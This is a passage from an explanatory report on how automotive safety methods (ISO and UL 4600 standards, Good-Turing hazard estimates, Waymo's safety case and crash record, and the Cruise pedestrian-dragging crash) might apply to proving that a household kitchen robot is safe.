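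The same robot also shows how an instruction can go out of date. A host asked it to tell him when a visitor arrived, but it announced the visitor about ninety seconds after the two men had started talking. The robot had stored the request but not its purpose, and it did not check before speaking whether the message still mattered. The mistake was harmless in an office, but a robot with the same design could follow an outdated instruction to push a pan of hot oil across a hob.

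An instruction can also trigger a hazard when the robot misinterprets it. In the consortium's system, a language model matched free speech to a list of approved commands and stored the matches for reuse to save computation. Khalastchi notes that a wrong match could therefore persist. If the kitchen robot once took "do the hob" to mean "switch on the hob", it could repeat the mistake each time it heard the phrase.

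Driving has little that corresponds to the instructions a user gives a general-purpose robot. ISO's nearest category is direct misuse, such as activating a motorway function in a town, which it treats as a potential triggering condition. However, a user who asks a kitchen robot to wipe the hob is not misusing it. ISO also includes the goal of the task in the scenario, and its example is "staying between the lane markings". A carmaker can specify that goal once, whereas the kitchen robot's user can set a new goal with each instruction.

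In *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) by MISRA, a consortium that publishes guidance for the car industry, this difficulty enters the safety case at the top-level claim. That claim depends on definitions of the intended usage, foreseeable misuse, intended parties and intended environments. For a car, the intended usage takes one line: personal transport on the public road network. For the kitchen robot, defining the intended usage is as hard as writing the item definition was under ISO 26262.

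Once the engineers have found a trigger, they can modify the system, restrict the function or hand authority to a person. They could give the robot an infrared thermometer, forbid it to wipe a hob within half an hour of cooking, or have it ask the user to move the pan. The last option works only if the user can lift a pan of hot oil. Changes can also introduce new triggers. Infrared thermometers tend to read low on shiny metal, so the robot might mistake a hot steel pan for a cool one. Under the ISO standard, engineers therefore update the specification after a modification and analyze it again.

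The engineers then test the known scenarios. ISO divides this work into tests of sensing, planning and actuation, followed by tests of the integrated system. If a vision-language-action model maps images straight to movements, it has no separate plan to inspect, so testers must rely mainly on the integrated tests. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) comes close to a robot example because it illustrates a method for finding and evaluating triggers with a collision-avoidance function on a mobile-robot test rig. It leaves a quantitative argument about residual risk to future work.

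Testers search for unknown scenarios with long trials, randomised conditions and simulation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a way to automate part of this search by turning descriptions such as occlusion, clutter and narrow passages into layouts that a simulator can run. A layout counts as a triggering condition if the machine violates a safety constraint at any moment of the run. In kitchens, this could reveal dangerous arrangements that no engineer had pictured, but only ones made from features the simulator contains. For example, it would miss the danger of a hot ring if the simulator didn't model hob temperature.

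Finally, the engineers compare the remaining risk with the acceptance criterion. ISO's example of a criterion is one accident per X kilometres, with X taken from traffic statistics. To argue that the machine meets the criterion, the engineers also need a validation target, such as a test run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour. The section on Waymo covers what such runs can prove. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, but it suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk. A robot maker would struggle to set an equivalent accident rate for wiping a hob. Hospitals record burns, but calculating a rate per wipe also requires the number of times people wipe their hobs, and probably nobody has recorded that.

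### Estimating the chance of a new kind of hazard

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance of meeting something new while they were breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. Suppose a maker runs the kitchen robot through 10,000 episodes, each consisting of one instruction in one kitchen. Observers label each episode with the kind of hazard it showed, using the most serious one if there were several and "none" if there were none. If 40 kinds of hazard each appeared exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next episode shows a new kind is

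number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of episodes = 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4%.

*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains how the formula uses the kinds of hazard already seen to estimate the chance of meeting a new one. The explanation leaves out one episode at a time and checks whether its hazard would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. Of the 10,000 episodes here, 40 pass this check because their kind of hazard appears in none of the other 9,999. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist.

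At an estimated rate of 0.4% per instruction, a household that gives 20 instructions a day would see a kind of hazard absent from the tests about once every 12 or 13 days. Across 100,000 such households, this would happen about 8,000 times a day. The formula does not account for severity, so most of these episodes might be trivial.

It also assumes that every episode, including the next one, is an independent draw from the same mix. Suppose 9,500 of the test episodes were wiping tasks and 500 were cooking tasks, and the two groups share no hazards. Of the 40 kinds seen once, 10 came from wiping and 30 from cooking. The estimate for wiping alone is 10 in 9,500, or about 0.1%, while for cooking it is 30 in 500, or 6%. A household with the same mix as the tests gets the original figure:

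0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 6% = 0.4%.

A household that asks for cooking half the time gets about 3%, more than seven times as much, from the same robot and the same data. If it also asks the robot to fetch tablets, which the tests never included, the data give no estimate for that task. The episodes also may not be independent. If the maker ran all 10,000 in 50 kitchens with electric hobs, the robot would never have encountered a gas flame, however many times the tests were repeated.

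The result also depends on what counts as a kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the Good-Turing idea from states missing from the data to states with too few examples. They examined 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 states, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. At each step, more of the data fell into states with too few examples.

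Pal and colleagues divided a second set of recordings into even finer states and found that about 95% of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples. They obtained the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and they treat the match as evidence of a general property of machine learning in use. That seems too strong, since they chose how finely to divide the states in both cases. They also calculated these figures from observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to any state that never appeared. The figures therefore measure how sparse the data are but leave out unseen states, whose probability Good-Turing was designed to estimate.

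Their point about how finely hazards are classified still applies to the kitchen robot. If the maker merged the robot's hazards into four broad categories (heat, blades, falls and chemicals), each would probably appear many times in 10,000 episodes. No category would appear exactly once, so the estimate would drop from 0.4% to zero without any change to the robot.

### Coverage on the road and in the kitchen

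Carmakers also have to decide what counts as a kind of scenario, because no two drives are identical. They usually group scenarios into a finite number of categories and argue that their tests cover them. ISO 34503, the standard for describing an ODD, supplies much of the vocabulary. It divides operating conditions into scenery (such as road layout), environmental conditions (such as rain) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). ISO 34502 provides a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios, and its annexes cover how to segment the test space, how to use constrained random testing to find unknown critical scenarios, and whether there is enough traffic data to set the range of each parameter (ISO, 2022).

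The simplest measure of coverage, used in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), is the number of scenario classes observed in test drives divided by the number the engineers modelled. The paper also lists pairs of features that never occurred together, which are easier to interpret than a long list of missing classes.

A high coverage ratio can mean very little, however. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) gives the example of a catalogue with two categories, driving on a motorway and driving on any other road, which together cover every moment of every drive. The paper therefore distinguishes coverage from completeness, which requires that the data contain all relevant details of the ODD and that the scenarios describe them.

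Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, examine how much data a claim of completeness needs. They trained a model to sort recorded motorway traffic into catalogues of different sizes, then treated finding every category as a coupon collector's problem. The method calculates how many scenarios engineers must record to be, for example, 95% sure of having met every known category plus one hypothetical new one. If the new category made up one scenario in a thousand, finding it alone would require about 3,000 recordings. A finer catalogue describes traffic better but takes more data to fill. The method's weak point is that engineers choose the probability of the hypothetical category rather than measure it.

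*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that this search may never be good enough, even for cars. If triggering events have a heavy tail, meaning that many different rare events together account for much of the risk, finding enough of them to reach high confidence could cost more than any company can afford.

Open tasks make this worse, because the number of possible states is the product of the number of values each factor can take. Imagine that the kitchen robot has 50 tasks, 100 objects, 10 tools and 20 conditions of the room. That makes

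50 × 100 × 10 × 20 = 1,000,000 combinations.

Adding one task creates 20,000 more combinations, and adding one tool creates 100,000. Many make no sense, such as slicing a kettle with a sponge, so the number of meaningful combinations is smaller. Weather, roads and traffic also multiply for a car, but its only task is driving, so the task doesn't increase the total.

Testers can reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of values instead of every combination, but they would still need at least 5,000, because each of the 50 tasks has to be tested with each of the 100 objects. Pairwise tests can also miss a danger that arises only when three conditions combine. Wiping may be safe with a glass lid on a cold hob, and safe on a hot hob that the robot can detect, but unsafe when the lid hides the hot ring from the robot's thermometer. More fundamentally, the calculation requires a complete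 list of tasks, and no such list exists for the kitchen robot.

### Covering types of harm instead of tasks

A robot maker could reply that even an endless range of tasks can hurt people in only a limited number of ways. Hobs, oven trays and kettles all burn people, and knives, graters and broken glasses all cut them. If the same few types of harm recur whatever the user asks for, the maker could show that the robot controls each type without listing the tasks.

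The expected harm per instruction, introduced earlier, shows what this would achieve. Let p(t) again be the share of instructions that ask for task t. Let q(k, t) be the chance that one attempt at task t causes harm of type k, and s(k) the worst harm of that type. Then the expected harm R satisfies

R ≤ Σ p(t) × q(k, t) × s(k), summed over all tasks and all types of harm.

The unknown shares p(t) are still there, so simply relabelling the hazards gains nothing. But suppose a safeguard keeps the chance of harm type k below some ceiling c(k) in every task. Because the shares add up to one, they drop out:

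R ≤ Σ c(k) × s(k), summed over types of harm only.

The maker no longer needs to know what people will ask for, which is an advantage. But the ceiling has to hold for tasks nobody has tried, and an average from past episodes can't guarantee that. A physical mechanism is more likely to make it hold. The wrist monitor described earlier, which keeps the gripper shut while it holds a heavy load, works the same way for a kettle as for a casserole. A limit on the arm's force would also apply to every task.

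The reply is weaker for hazards that the robot has to recognise, because in ISO's chain from trigger to harm, a short list of harms can coexist with an endless list of triggering conditions. A robot that detects hot rings perfectly may still open a microwaved bag of vegetables towards someone's face, because the steam is inside the bag. Both injuries are burns, but evidence that the robot avoids hot rings is almost no evidence that it avoids steam. "Heat" as a hazard type would then resemble the two-category catalogue of roads, fully covered but uninformative. A stricter rule would put two hazards in the same type only if the same safeguard stops both. Steam and hot rings would then be separate types, and the list would grow.

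Some harms also depend on context, such as whom an item is for or what it is mixed with. Tablets that help one person can poison another, and a sensor that recognises medicine would not show whose it is. Bleach and acidic descaler are ordinary cleaning products, but mixing them releases chlorine gas. The maker could classify both hazards as chemical, but no single physical limit on the robot would prevent them.

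A maker could test this reply by fixing the list of harm types in advance, then observing the robot on tasks drawn at random from real requests and counting near misses as well as injuries. People who did not write the list should classify the events. If the reply is right, new types of harm should become rare even as new tasks keep arriving. The Good-Turing count works here too, with tasks in place of episodes. If 6 types of harm each appeared in only one of 200 tasks, the maker should expect about 6 ÷ 200 = 0.03 new types per further task, or one new type in about every 33 tasks.

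Finding no new types of harm would not be enough, because the safeguards also have to work on unfamiliar tasks. The maker could set aside some tasks during development and compare each safeguard's failure rate on those tasks with its rate on the rest. Suppose the heat safeguard misses one hazard in 1,000 on familiar tasks and one in 50 on the tasks set aside. Coverage by type would have failed for heat, even though no new type of harm had appeared. Similar failure rates would support coverage by type for those safeguards, though a trial of this size could still miss a rare and severe type of harm.

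## Waymo's safety case and what road miles can prove

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs a ride-hailing service without human drivers in several American cities. It has published the structure of its safety case and a crash record long enough to compare with human driving. It also gradually expanded what its cars were allowed to do as the evidence grew, which makes it a useful precedent for grading claims about robots.

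### How Waymo builds its case

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) explains how Waymo decides that a car is ready for a new use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) organises those methods into a safety case. Its top-level claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, the same concept of safety used in ISO 26262 and the SOTIF standard.

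The claim covers the whole ride-hailing service, including dispatch, roadside help and the staff who assist cars remotely. It excludes Waymo's goods deliveries, although the delivery vehicles used the same driving system, because Favarò and colleagues wanted the case to describe one specific use. By that standard, even a safety case for "a household robot" would be too broad.

Favarò and colleagues divide hazards into three categories. The kitchen examples are additions.

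| Category | Waymo's example | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural (built into the machine) | The placement of the sensors leaves a blind spot | The arm blocks the camera's view of the hob |
| Behavioural (how the machine acts) | The car gets too close to other road users | The robot swings a pan past someone's face |
| In-service operational (the rest of the service) | A malicious person gains access to the vehicle | A stranger shouts an instruction through an open window |

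Each category needs its own acceptance criteria, with measurable targets. For behavioural hazards, the criteria have to span five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car started the conflict or responded to someone else's mistake
- whether the criterion concerns obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the system is intact or degraded by a fault
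- whether the criterion applies to single events or to overall rates

The last dimension matters because a good average can hide a serious flaw. If the kitchen robot always handed over scissors blade first, its overall injury rate might still be low because people rarely ask for scissors. A tester applying a criterion for single events would find the problem the first time they asked for a pair.

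Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards. Such a list is hard to compile for driving and, as the previous section explained, harder when users choose the tasks. As part of the method, reviewers also check whether the case's criteria are reasonable and together support the top-level claim, and whether the evidence is reliable and broad enough.

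Outsiders can't repeat that check because the 2023 paper presents a method without results, and Webb and colleagues call the performance criteria conservative without publishing the thresholds. Waymo (2025) described twelve criteria for approving a release, but acknowledged that the industry has no consensus on how to show readiness. The accompanying paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), treats each approval as an assessment of the residual risk of one new deployment.

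### From a safety driver to an empty seat

Waymo enters a new area in stages. People first drive the cars. The automated system then drives, with a trained operator on board who can take over. Waymo removes the operator only after its most detailed review, and driverless service starts with a small area and few trips.

Before that review, engineers need to estimate how the car would have driven without an operator. One method replays recorded drives in simulation with the new software in control. Another uses supervised drives on real roads, and whenever the operator takes over, engineers simulate what would have happened if the software had stayed in control. Both methods depend on a model of how other road users would have reacted, which Webb and colleagues admit is uncertain. The engineers then compare the predicted collision rates, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark for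 the same operational design domain (ODD).

A robot maker could copy the supervised-driving method. A supervisor would stop the arm whenever its movement looked dangerous, and engineers would simulate what would have happened in the next few seconds without the stop. If the robot was carrying soup, the simulation would have to predict how the soup would move and whether a toddler would reach for the bowl.

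Each approval applies to one configuration of the system, one use and one ODD. A new software version, a major hardware change, the removal of the operator and a significant expansion of the ODD all require a new decision. Even streets with a 25 mph limit may need a different analysis from streets with mixed limits. After a release, engineers on call day and night can restrict all or part of the fleet.

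By September 2020, Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of those without a human driver. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in the first million driverless miles. By June 2026, according to Waymo's Safety Impact page, the driverless total had reached 271.3 million miles, with 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

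Regulators also grant permission by operational design domain (ODD). California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger ODD for Waymo on 21 November 2025. Waymo then had to ask the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger ODD.

Waymo's safety claim is graded in practice, although the company doesn't number the grades. Driving with an operator needs less evidence than driving without one, and each new city, type of road or kind of weather needs more. The published crash comparison doesn't yet cover freeways or snow, because Waymo reports that it has driven only limited miles on freeways and that its current cities get no appreciable snow.

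These steps are easier for Waymo than they would be for a robot maker, partly because Waymo keeps direct control of its cars. Webb and colleagues contrast this with a typical consumer product launch. A company that sells kitchen robots would need a way to withdraw permissions remotely, and owners would have to accept that. Waymo's steps also change only the conditions in which its cars drive, whereas a kitchen robot's next step is often a new task.

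### What UL 4600 asks for

The 2023 paper takes its definition of a safety case from UL 4600, the standard that lists the topics a safety case must address. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, these include risk analysis, testing, data integrity, maintenance over the machine's life and interaction with people who aren't driving. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, define a pass mark or require any particular technology. A company could therefore address every topic and still have a machine too dangerous to release.

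That flexibility makes UL 4600 easier to apply to a robot than ISO 26262, because a maker doesn't have to treat a learned model as ordinary software. But much of the standard's practical help is in its lists of prompts for engineers to consider. According to UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the first edition used light road vehicles as its example and made no specific attempt to cover other machines. The scope text published by GlobalSpec, a standards catalogue, describes the lists as non-exhaustive, and design teams are expected to add items that suit their product and its domain. The kitchen robot's makers would have to write their own prompts about knives, steam and medicines.

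UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements tied specifically to safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes leading indicators, such as the number of pedestrians that one sensor fails to detect, from lagging ones, such as the number of collisions. Leading indicators can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.

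SPIs can also test the assumptions in a safety case while the machine is in use. Suppose the case for letting the kitchen robot carry hot drinks assumes that a child is within a metre on no more than one trip in 100. The robot could record how often this happens. If it happens on one trip in 10 in a particular home, the case no longer supports carrying hot drinks there, and the maker can withdraw that permission before anyone is scalded. A similar indicator could track the share of instructions that ask for tasks absent from the tests. Both indicators would depend on the robot recognising children and sorting tasks correctly, so the maker would also need evidence of how often it makes mistakes in doing so.

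### The crash record to June 2026

Waymo compares the number of crashes its driverless cars have with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and percentages, and the intervals are calculated from those counts. The intervals treat the human rate as exact, which makes little difference because the human figures come from billions of miles.

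| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The results have been fairly stable as mileage has grown. A Waymo comparison at 7.1 million miles, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer at 220 million miles, and the figure was the same at 271 million.

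The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Among crashes with any reported injury, Waymo had 15 collisions between vehicles at intersections against 404 expected, and 7 crashes with pedestrians against 93 expected. It had 88 rear-end collisions against 169 expected, and these make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* offers a partial check because it compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to the federal regulator, which requires no mileage figures. Its results agree in direction with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but they can't confirm the overall rate.

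Most of the difficulty is in setting the human benchmark. Waymo calculates it from police crash records and government mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates. It then weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. For example, if half of Waymo's miles were in a district where people crash six times per million miles and half in one where they crash twice, the benchmark would be four crashes per million miles, even if most human driving were in the safer district.

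Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. Americans had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the crashed-vehicle rate is the right kind of benchmark. Compared with the crash rate, a fleet that drove like an average person would seem about 1.7 times as dangerous.

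The choice of benchmark can also change the result more than the car's own performance does. Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56). But it is 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix, because the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

### Objections to the comparison

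People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for any reported injury using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. This correction may be unreliable, especially since underreporting may differ between cities. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to the figures for airbags and serious injuries.

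The average human driver is also easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Waymo replies that the comparison measures its effect on current road safety, and that nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), used a tougher benchmark: human drivers of recent car models. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims.

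A driverless car sometimes has nobody inside to injure, which could explain part of the reduction in injuries. Waymo answers that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in serious injuries comes from empty seats.

Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records don't count untouched vehicles. If a Waymo car braked suddenly and two drivers behind it swerved into each other, the crash would not count against Waymo. Leaving these crashes out makes the comparison fair, but it also hides a kind of harm that a new type of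 driver might cause more often.

The crash record also combines data from many versions of the software and hardware. Waymo defends this as common practice in vehicle safety research and notes that splitting the data into smaller groups would give less certain results. But the combined record can't show that the latest version is safe. Waymo relies on its safety case to show that, and treats the crash record as a check on the process that approved each release.

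The amount of evidence also varies by city. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, which the page shows as a 100% reduction. At the human rate, only about 1.9 such crashes would be expected over those 8.6 million miles, so a fleet that drove no better than people would have had about a 15% chance of recording none. Confidence about serious injuries in Atlanta therefore depends heavily on the record from other cities, which is reasonable to use because the task is the same.

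### How many miles without a failure

RAND, an American research institute, asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) whether test driving alone could show that driverless cars are safe. A short calculation gives part of the answer.

Let r be the chance of a failure on each mile, and assume that miles are independent and r stays constant. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn) when r is small.

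To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the tester needs a run so long that a car with a failure rate of r would complete it cleanly only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05, which is 1/20, gives

n = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r.

RAND used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's result that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate that low. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet could cover it in about 69 weeks at the rate of over 4 million miles a week that the company reported in an earlier update.

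A single death during the run would raise the requirement from about 3 ÷ r to 4.74 ÷ r, or roughly 435 million miles. Even a run without deaths would show only that the car is probably no worse than the average driver. Showing an improvement takes far more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, but criticises the statistical method behind it as inaccurate when crashes are few.

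The table applies the formula to Waymo's driverless mileage. For each total, it shows the highest death rate that could not have been ruled out at 95% confidence if nobody had died.

| Date | Driverless miles | Upper bound on deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 74,000 | 4,050 |
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | 42 |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 1.1 |

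In 2020, even a perfect driverless record would have been compatible with a death rate about 3,700 times the human one, so Waymo's decision to expand had to rest on simulation, supervised driving and engineering analysis. The 2026 figure is close to the human rate, but it applies only if there were no deaths, and Waymo's page does not report deaths separately. The company says it still has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

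Injuries are much easier to study than deaths because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the national rate that RAND cites for 2013, the formula requires only about 3.9 million injury-free miles. This is why Waymo could publish a meaningful comparison of injury crashes years before it could publish one for deaths.

### Three thousand clean episodes in a kitchen

The same formula applies to the kitchen robot, with episodes in place of miles. Suppose the maker runs 3,000 episodes of one instruction each, and none fails. At 95% confidence, the failure rate is below ln(20) ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. A household that gives 20 instructions a day might still see a failure every 50 days, so whether 0.1% is good enough depends on how serious a failure is.

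The bound also holds only for the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose the 3,000 episodes divide as shown in the table. The table uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because the approximation is inaccurate when n is small.

| Task | Clean episodes | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping surfaces | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Loading the dishwasher | 900 | 0.33% |
| Carrying hot liquid | 97 | 3% |
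| Using a knife | 3 | 63% |
| Fetching medicine | 0 | None |

A robot that failed at knife tasks 63% of the time would still complete three in a row about one time in 20. The overall figure of 0.1% does not rule out such a high failure rate because knife tasks made up only one test episode in 1,000. If one in ten of a household's instructions called for a knife task, knife failures alone could affect about 6% of its instructions, which would still be consistent with the test results.

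To bring the bound on the knife failure rate down to 0.1%, the maker would need 3,000 knife episodes without a failure. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours of supervised work, which a company could easily do. But slicing a soft loaf is much easier than cutting a raw squash, so the maker would face the same problem within knife tasks. A new version of the robot's policy would also weaken the evidence, because the formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant.

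Bounds like these could support the separate task grades argued for in the first section. For example, a robot might be allowed to handle hot liquids only under supervision.

### One task, a stable mix and a human baseline

Waymo's road evidence relies on three conditions that a household robot lacks. The first is that the cars perform a single task, so miles driven in Phoenix can count, with some caution, towards a claim about Atlanta. A robot maker can meet this condition by limiting a claim to one task, but every other task then needs its own evidence.

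The mix of exposure also has to be stable or at least measurable. Waymo's mix changes as it expands, but the company knows where its cars drive and has human crash rates for those places, so it can adjust its comparison with human drivers. As the exposure ratings showed, the kitchen robot's mix depends on the household and can change at any time. The maker could log the instructions the robot receives and recalculate the risk, but only for tasks with a known failure rate.

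The human baseline is probably the hardest to replace. Police and governments have spent decades recording crashes and estimating mileage, but there is no such record for household tasks like wiping the hob. It is also unclear whom the robot should match. An able-bodied adult might be a fair standard for a busy family, but someone with a severe tremor may face a much higher risk when making tea alone.

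A maker could build part of the baseline by filming volunteers doing the same tasks in the same kitchens. This would work for common mishaps. If people spilled something on one trip in 200, then 3,000 filmed trips would show about 15 spills, enough for a rough comparison with the robot.

Serious injuries are too rare for this method. Suppose people cut themselves badly once in every 200,000 knife tasks. To show that the robot is no worse than people, the maker would need about 600,000 knife tasks without a serious cut. Ten thousand homes could supply them in two months if the robot did one knife task a day in each, but it would be using knives in all of those homes before the maker had the evidence.

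## The Cruise pedestrian collision and the assumption that stopping is safe

No test programme covers everything a machine will meet, so driverless cars have a fallback, which is to stop in a safe place when they can't continue safely. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a company in which General Motors held a majority stake, hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while carrying out this fallback.

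Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024) merged their timelines and drew safety lessons that both firms had treated as outside their scope. He recommends assuming that the two reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

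### Two impacts and a pull-over

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars set off towards a crossing on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian stepped onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

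| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her, and a wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
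| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it considered only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the robotaxi's lane, would have avoided contact. Yet its summary states that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her two seconds earlier. Those statements are hard to reconcile, and Koopman relies on the calculation. Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her.

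The dragging had a different cause. After the impact, the software classified the collision using the object positions it had tracked just beforehand. The car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the laser scanners, leaving only a raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact.

Because of that mistake, the software ordered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over out of traffic, instead of an emergency stop. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so the software did not accept the position. The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then moved off again.

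One of the car's cameras had the pedestrian's lower legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped dragging her because her body resisted its motion and one wheel turned out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

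### Permits, fines and disclosure

On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for deployment (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). It left the permit for testing with a safety driver in place (CBS News, *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*). In terms of graded claims, the regulator lowered Cruise's grade without banning its cars from the road. Cruise then paused driverless operations in every city and recalled 950 vehicles for a software update that, it said, would have kept the robotaxi still after the impact.

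One reason for the suspension was that Cruise had not told the DMV about the pull-over when they met the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before that meeting. The staff who briefed regulators relied on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it themselves, but internet problems probably disrupted the video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead.

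Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. California's Public Utilities Commission added $112,500, which was the maximum penalty of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition, according to Fortune (2024).

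Graded permissions work only if manufacturers report this kind of event honestly. If a kitchen robot dropped a pan, scalded someone and then drove over them, but its maker reported only the dropped pan, the regulator would not know which permission to withdraw.

### One fallback for every surprise

The robotaxi was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the state a system should enter when it cannot continue safely. Despite the name, this state does not necessarily carry the lowest possible risk. Koopman points out that the driving-automation standard SAE J3016 defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that safety is outside the standard's stated scope.

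A car can stop in several ways. Cruise ranked its vehicles' malfunctions by how much driving ability remained. A car with a moderate fault could pull over. One that had lost part of its main driving system would slow gradually while avoiding junctions and other high-risk areas. One that had lost the whole main system would stop quickly in its lane.

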